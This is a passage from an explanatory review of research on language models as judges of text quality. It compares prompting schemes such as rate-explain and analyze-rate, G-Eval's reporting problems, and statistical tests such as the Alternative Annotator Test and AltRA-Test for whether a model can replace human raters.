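Rate-explain and analyze-rate both beat score only on every quality. They also beat the full G-Eval method with auto-CoT, whose mean r is 0.39 with the same model. Analyze-rate has a slightly higher mean r than rate-explain, but their mean τ is the same, and rate-explain is better for relevance. For coherence, analyze-rate's r exceeds the 0.581 that Chiang and Lee calculated from GPT-4's G-Eval scores, but GPT-4 is ahead on the other three qualities.

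On Topical-Chat the advantage of explaining is much less clear. The table gives the mean r over its four qualities.

| Instruction | Dataset level | Document level |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Free text | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Rate-explain | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Analyze-rate | – | 0.60 |

Free text does as well as rate-explain here, so the gain over score only may come from removing the restriction rather than from the explanations. For coherence and engagingness, both rate-explain and analyze-rate have a lower document-level r than score only, although the drop for engagingness with analyze-rate is tiny.

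The dash replaces a figure that is probably a mistake. In the preprint's dataset-level table, all four r values for analyze-rate match those in the document-level table to three decimals. No other instruction has matching values, so Chiang and Lee most likely copied the row from one table to the other. The mistake makes analyze-rate look far better than it was. For groundedness, the dataset-level table lists 0.725 for analyze-rate and 0.358 for score only, an apparent gain of 0.37. When both values are calculated the same way, the gain is 0.06.

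Besides dropping the restriction, free text also words the question differently from score only. Its question often restates the criterion, such as how well the sentences of a summary fit together, and this could help by itself. The wording may also explain why r was slightly lower than with score only in one case, relevance on SummEval. The question there is whether the summary is relevant and also whether it contains only the important information, so a model has to combine two yes-or-no answers into one rating. Comparing rate-explain with score only is cleaner because both use the same form and differ only in the instruction about what to write on it.

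Chiang and Lee advise always asking ChatGPT to explain or analyze when it rates. Neither rating first nor analyzing first was reliably better, so they suggest that researchers can also collect some ratings each way and average them. They consider auto-CoT optional. They tested only one model and two tasks, and they recommend that users check the method on their own task first.

### Why reasons written after the rating might help

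Analyze-rate could help because a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on those before it. An analysis written before the rating can therefore influence it, whereas an explanation written afterward, as in rate-explain, cannot.

The instruction itself must therefore make the difference, since the model reads it before rating. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model that has to explain its rating tends to choose one that is easy to explain, and that such ratings are closer to human ones. They did not test this conjecture.

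Their free-text results give some reason for doubt. They had first assumed that free text worked better because it let ChatGPT justify its ratings, but they found that most answers contained only a number, just as with score only. The ratings improved without an explanation or a request for one. Perhaps the words "scores ONLY" make ChatGPT's ratings worse, and any prompt without them does better. One way to test this would be to ask for a rating followed by something unrelated to it, such as a translation of the summary. If the correlation rose as much as with rate-explain, the ease of explaining a rating could not be the cause.

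Whatever the cause, ChatGPT gives its reasons after the rating with rate-explain, so they are not a record of how it reached that rating. A researcher who wants reasons that could have affected the score has to ask for the analysis first.

### Temperature and assigned roles

Chiang and Lee checked whether their advice held on SummEval under other settings. They lowered the temperature, and in separate tests they began the prompt by giving the model a role, either a careful professional hired to evaluate texts or a helpful, honest AI assistant. The table gives the mean r over the four qualities.

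| Setting | G-Eval (auto-CoT, score only) | Rate-explain | Analyze-rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no role | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Temperature 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Human evaluator role | 0.29 | – | 0.50 |
| AI assistant role | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Rate-explain and analyze-rate did better than G-Eval on every quality in every setting for which the table gives a figure. The dash again marks a likely copying error. For rate-explain with the human evaluator role, the preprint repeats the four figures from temperature 0.7.

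Chiang and Lee also conclude that both kinds of explanation are more robust to temperature than G-Eval. This is clearly right for rate-explain, but analyze-rate lost 0.08 between temperatures 1 and 0.3, nearly as much as G-Eval's 0.09, and its r for relevance dropped from 0.444 to 0.319. Both held up much better than G-Eval when the prompt assigned a role.

G-Eval's sensitivity to temperature may come from its scoring method, which gets decimals from the variation among repeated answers. A lower temperature reduces that variation. For the summary that receives a 3 with probability 0.6 and a 4 with probability 0.4, a temperature of 0.3 changes the probabilities to about 0.79 and 0.21, and the expected average drops from 3.4 to 3.2. Scores then cluster around whole numbers, which makes small differences in quality harder to detect.

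Chiang and Lee also varied the number of answers, averaging 20 at temperature 1 but only five in the other settings. In the same example, the average of 20 answers would typically differ from the true value of 3.4 by about 0.11, and the average of five by about 0.22. They report that the results hardly depend on the number of answers once there are at least five. Even so, comparisons within a row of the table are more reliable than comparisons between the temperature 1 row and the others.

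### Problems with G-Eval's own numbers

Chiang and Lee could not reproduce the correlations that Liu and colleagues had reported for G-Eval. Their results were quite different even though they used the official code and only had to calculate the correlations from the GPT-4 answers that Liu and colleagues had released. The prompts behind those answers also included auto-CoT for three of the qualities but not for fluency.

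The fluency prompt had a more serious fault. It set a scale of 1 to 3, but the human raters had used a scale of 1 to 5 and rather different criteria. A shorter scale leaves less room to separate good summaries from very good ones, though it need not lower r if the ratings keep the same spacing. When Chiang and Lee tried the mismatched prompt with analyze-rate, r fell significantly. They think a model follows the criteria more closely when it analyzes the text first, so wrong criteria do more damage. They wrote a new fluency prompt for their experiments, and they take the result as support for their first study's rule that a model should get the same instructions as the human raters.

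The fluency figure seems to have changed between versions of G-Eval's results. Microsoft's *Evaluating the performance of LLM summarization prompts*, which describes a later implementation of the method, lists GPT-4's ρ for fluency with the original prompts as 0.455, while the published article lists 0.506. The other three figures match the article. Neither fluency figure produces the printed average of 0.514, since the mean of the four is 0.523 with 0.455 and 0.536 with 0.506.

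Microsoft also rewrote the prompts and improved the program that extracts the scores. Compared with the figures it lists for the original, ρ rose by 0.09 for fluency and fell by 0.07 for coherence and 0.06 for relevance. The average barely changed, from 0.514 to 0.516. The changes for these three qualities are several times larger than the gain Liu and colleagues found from auto-CoT, so a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between two versions of a prompt is weak evidence that one is better.

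## Tests across many datasets: explanations and the replacement of human raters

Chiang and Lee based their advice to ask for explanations on one model and two datasets. Other researchers have since tried similar prompts on dozens of models and many more kinds of text, and the benefit often disappeared. They have also developed statistical tests for whether a model can replace a human rater, the question of Chiang and Lee's first study.

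### Scoring with and without reasoning first

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested how well GPT-4o and three small open models could judge which of two chatbot answers was better. The pairs came from two collections with human labels, RewardBench (2,985 pairs) and MT-Bench (1,132 pairs on which the human judges were unanimous). In the simplest setting, the model scored each answer separately from 1 to 9, and the answer with the higher score won. A tie earned the model half a point.

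Each judge did this once with a brief explanation before the score and once without. Wang and colleagues also calculated the scores in two ways, as the mode (the most likely score) and as the mean (the average of all possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, as in G-Eval). The table gives accuracy on RewardBench in percent, first with the explanation and then without.

| Judge | Mode: with / without | Mean: with / without |
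|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 / 84.0 | 87.4 / 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 / 72.2 | 72.7 / 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 / 62.7 | 63.8 / 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 / 66.0 | 64.6 / 75.2 |

When the mean was used, judges did better without the explanation in 30 of 40 cases, which covered four judges, five sets of questions and two ways of scoring (one answer at a time, or both in the same prompt). Most of the gain came from the small models. For GPT-4o, the difference on RewardBench was 0.6 points, and on MT-Bench it did slightly better with the explanation, at 83.6% against 83.2%.

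Explaining first usually helped when the judges named the better answer without giving scores. Without an explanation, Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%, well below chance. Wang and colleagues think comparing two answers directly is too hard for small models unless they reason first.

### How one line of reasoning narrows the scores

Suppose a judge is equally likely to write either of two analyses of a summary. One praises its clear order and leads to a 4, and the other notices a missing fact and leads to a 3. If the judge has to score at once, it can divide the probability between 3 and 4. Once it has written the favorable analysis, almost all the probability goes to 4. With a for an analysis and s for a score, the full distribution is:

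p(s) = Σ p(a) × p(s | a)

Wang and colleagues had the judge write its explanation by always choosing the most likely next token, so the mean they calculated covers only the scores that could follow that one explanation. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, the standard deviation of the scores averaged 0.039 with reasoning and 0.103 without, on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 0.3 and 0.8 points on the original scale). With reasoning, the spread is so small that the mean is nearly the same as the mode and loses the small differences that separate two answers of similar quality.

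This may explain why analyze-rate still worked for Chiang and Lee. They usually averaged 20 sampled answers, each with its own analysis, so their average approximates the whole sum in the formula. In the example, that average would be about 3.5, while a single analysis gives 3 or 4. This explanation is an inference, since neither group compared one analysis with many. It fits the drop in analyze-rate's correlations at lower temperatures, where the analyses vary less, but Chiang and Lee also averaged fewer answers there. The tasks also differ. Wang and colleagues measured how often a judge picked the better answer, while Chiang and Lee measured correlations with human ratings.

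None of this counts against rate-explain, where the rating comes before the explanation. Wang and colleagues did not test that order.

### Mixed results, and a guideline that persists

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how consistent 13 judges were. They collected 650 questions with six answers each and had every judge compare all 15 pairs of answers to each question in both orders. A consistent judge prefers the same answer whichever comes first, and its preferences fit into a single ranking. The six answers came from models of very different strength in an easy version of the test and from a single model in a hard version.

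The judge models normally wrote an explanation before giving a verdict. When Feng and colleagues asked for the verdict alone, most judges became less consistent. On the hard version, Qwen3-30B became 52% less consistent, while a few strong models such as DeepSeek-V3 stayed as consistent or improved.

A judge can be consistent without agreeing with people, for example by always preferring the longer answer. Feng and colleagues found that more consistent models also made fewer errors on two benchmarks with known correct answers. But they compared different models, so their finding does not establish that a prompt that makes one model more consistent also makes it more accurate.

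In another experiment, they had a judge write its own criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair of answers. This reduced reversed verdicts when the two answers swapped places by 16.1%, and contradictions in the overall ranking by 11.0%. Criteria written for a particular question may help more than the single list of evaluation steps that G-Eval's auto-CoT generates for a whole task.

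Dang, Le and Nguyen (2026) still repeat the 2023 advice to ask for explanations. In *End-to-End Chatbot Evaluation with Adaptive Reasoning and Uncertainty Filtering*, they cite Chiang and Lee's second study and write that doing so "consistently leads to better correlations with human judgments". This claim is stronger than the study's own results on Topical-Chat support.

Dang and colleagues' own experiment also gave mixed results. They had six models judge 300 chatbot answers to questions about Vietnamese news as "true", "false" or "not given", and compared a prompt that asked for the label at once with one that let the model reason in up to three steps of its own choosing. Reasoning raised the average accuracy over the three labels for three models, most for Gemini 1.5 Flash (0.72 to 0.81). Accuracy did not change for one model and fell for two, including GPT-4o (0.85 to 0.78). The smaller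 differences mean little, because only 30 answers were "false" and 31 "not given", so a single answer in either group moves the average by about 0.01.

### Twenty datasets with the instructions for human raters

In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) applied something close to LLM evaluation on a much larger scale. They assembled 20 datasets with over 70,000 items that people had already rated, including translations, summaries, conversations and medical questions. They gave eleven models the human raters' original instructions where available. Unlike Chiang and Lee, they told the models not to explain their answers. They also tried asking for reasoning first, adding rated examples and rewording the prompts, but none of these changes systematically improved the results.

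The results vary widely across datasets. GPT-4o's Spearman's ρ with human ratings was 0.82 for solutions to school mathematics problems and 0.17 for one set of Chinese–English translations. The collection includes both datasets from Chiang and Lee's second study, SummEval and Topical-Chat. On SummEval, the correlations for the six models that almost always gave a usable answer ranged from 0.19 to 0.54. Mixtral-8x22B, an open model, had the highest, and GPT-4o had 0.35. On Topical-Chat's graded qualities, no model exceeded 0.28, whereas a single person's ratings correlated at 0.56 with the combined ratings of the group.

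On graded ratings, all the models agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely more on surface features, which models also pick up, but they call this speculative. The expert and non-expert ratings come from different datasets, so differences between the tasks may account for some of the gap. If the pattern is real, Chiang and Lee held their models to a harder standard by hiring teachers instead of Mechanical Turk workers.

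### A test against each human rater

People disagree with one another too, so a correlation of 0.5 is not enough to tell whether a model can replace a rater. The model should be compared with a single person, which is not quite what Chiang and Lee did.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a way to test whether a language model can replace human raters. They leave out one human rater at a time and check, for each item, whether that person's rating or the model's is closer to the remaining raters' ratings.

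Suppose three teachers rate a story 4, 4 and 2, and the model rates it 3. The model beats the teacher who chose 2 because its rating is one point from each of the other teachers' ratings, while that teacher's is two points away. It also beats each teacher who chose 4, because the root-mean-square distance from the other teachers' ratings of 4 and 2 is 1.0 for the model and 1.4 for that teacher. The model therefore wins all three comparisons, even though no teacher gave a 3. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for numerical ratings, the ideal judge under this test always gives the average of the human ratings.

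They then count, over all items, how often the model is at least as close as the rater and how often the rater is at least as close as the model. Because models are cheaper, the model's share may be somewhat lower, with an allowance of 10 percentage points against crowd workers, 15 against skilled raters and 20 against experts. The model beats a rater if its share is significantly above the rater's share minus the allowance. It passes the test if it beats at least half the raters, after a correction for running several tests at once.

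Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On every dataset except MT-Bench, at least one model passed with some prompt. On SummEval, no model passed with instructions alone, even with the generous allowance for experts, but two passed when the prompt also included four rated examples.

The next table gives the SummEval results for the four models they tested with several prompts. Each cell contains Pearson's r with the human ratings, followed by the share of raters the model beat, where 0.5 is a pass. Both are averages over 100 random samples of 100 items.

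| Model | Instructions only | Four examples | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.47 / 0.00 | 0.60 / 0.41 | 0.47 / 0.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.42 / 0.00 | 0.57 / 0.59 | 0.49 / 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.52 / 0.00 | 0.58 / 0.28 | 0.58 / 0.03 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.49 / 0.00 | 0.60 / 0.77 | 0.56 / 0.00 |

Asking the models to reason before rating raised Pearson's r for three of the four, as it had for ChatGPT in Chiang and Lee's experiment on the same dataset. But all four still failed the test for replacing a human rater, which, unlike r, depends on how close a model's ratings are to the human ones. GPT-4o had an r of 0.58 both with examples and with reasoning, but it beat far more raters with the examples. Calderon and colleagues think the examples helped because they brought the models' use of the scale closer to the human raters'. Across the five datasets on which they compared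 prompts, asking for reasoning first lowered performance in 45% of cases.

Measuring closeness can also be misleading. On the full SummEval dataset, Mistral-7B had the lowest correlation with the human ratings (0.12) but was at least as close as a randomly chosen rater 62% of the time. GPT-4o had the highest correlation (0.54) but met that standard only 48% of the time. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to an uneven spread of ratings. When most human ratings are 5s, a model that gives almost every summary a 5 will usually be close, even if its ratings don't separate good summaries from bad ones.

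The results also differ by quality. Most of the models passed for coherence and relevance but failed for consistency and fluency.

### AltRA-Test

The Alternative Annotator Test needs the same people to rate many of the same items, which crowd workers seldom do. Its three inventors and further colleagues therefore developed a version that works with any set of raters. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, measure what happens to human agreement when a model takes one person's place:

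1. Draw a random sample of items, as large as the dataset, in which an item can appear more than once.
2. Pick three human ratings at random for each item. These form the human panel.
3. Copy each panel and replace one of its ratings, chosen at random, with the model's. This is the mixed panel.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha over all the human panels and over all the mixed panels.
5. Calculate the margin, which is the loss of agreement to accept: margin = 0.1 × (1 − human alpha).
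6. Subtract the human alpha from the mixed alpha and add the margin.
7. Repeat these steps many times (Omar and colleagues used 300 repetitions on real data). The model passes if the fifth percentile of the results is above zero, so that about 95% of them are positive.

If human alpha is 0.40, the margin is 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.06, and the mixed panels' alpha may fall as low as 0.34. If it averages 0.37, the result in step 6 averages 0.03, but the model passes only if that result varies little between repetitions. Assuming a normal distribution, a standard deviation of 0.01 puts the fifth percentile at about 0.014, so the model passes, while a standard deviation of 0.03 puts it at about −0.019, so the model fails.

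Omar and colleagues chose the 10% margin by simulating raters on items whose correct answers were known. With 200 items, models that were more accurate than the human raters passed 98% of the time, and less accurate ones passed about 1% of the time. Results were similar on photographs with known labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Story quality has no known correct answers, and the test cannot detect errors that models and people share.

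They then ran the test on 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model can handle every kind of material, so they tested 201 model-dataset pairs.

| Prompt | Passes out of 201 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 75 | 37.3% |
| Five rated examples | 71 | 35.3% |
| Reasoning first (the default) | 71 | 35.3% |
| Majority vote of these three | 83 | 41.3% |
| Each model's best prompt | 95 | 47.3% |

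Asking models to reason first did no better than giving them instructions alone, possibly because Omar and colleagues had asked for only mild reasoning effort. When they varied the effort for three Gemini models on five datasets, high effort beat low effort in 10 of 15 cases. The majority vote across prompts did better than any single prompt, which is consistent with Chiang and Lee's suggestion to combine ratings from different instructions.

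The figure of 95 is somewhat inflated because it counts each model's best result from up to five attempts on the same items. The test's guarantee against false passes depends on the researcher fixing the prompt beforehand. A researcher choosing among prompts should do so on one set of items and run the test on another.

Whether a model passed depended much more on the task than on the prompt. With the default prompt, every model passed when rating restaurant reviews by number of stars, and none passed when rating how persuasive an argument was or how severe hate speech was. In 49 of the 71 passes, agreement was higher with the model on the panel than without it.

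On SummEval, two of the 11 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, passed with their best prompts. When Omar and colleagues applied the older test to the same ratings, with an allowance of 10 points, six models passed. Across the datasets where both tests were possible, they produced the same result in 68 of 94 cases. A researcher who reports that a model can replace human raters therefore needs to say which test the model passed.

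### What the teachers' disagreement means for such a test

Chiang and Lee's story experiment has the right design for AltRA-Test, with three raters for every story and twice the minimum number of items that Omar and colleagues recommend. But Omar and colleagues advise using the test only where agreement among the human raters, measured by alpha, is at least 0.2. Only two of the teachers' eight alphas (four qualities for each of two kinds of story) reach that level.

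The threshold exists because the margin grows as human agreement falls. If a model assigns ratings at random, in the same proportions as the teachers, its ratings agree with theirs only by chance. In a panel of three, two of the three pairs of raters include the model, so alpha drops to about a third of its value. If the teachers' alpha is 0.40, it falls to 0.13, and the loss of 0.27 far exceeds the margin of 0.06. If their alpha is 0.05, as it was for the relevance of the human stories, the loss is only 0.03 and the margin is 0.095, so the random model would probably pass. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, random models never passed when human alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2, but they passed in 62% to 92% of runs when it was below 0.05.

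The teachers agreed too little on likability for a pass on AltRA-Test to mean much. But their low alpha on relevance probably comes from differences in strictness, which the test would count as disagreement about the stories. Subtracting each teacher's average rating from that teacher's ratings, and doing the same for the model, before running the test could correct for this. If alpha then rose above 0.2, a pass on relevance would be informative.
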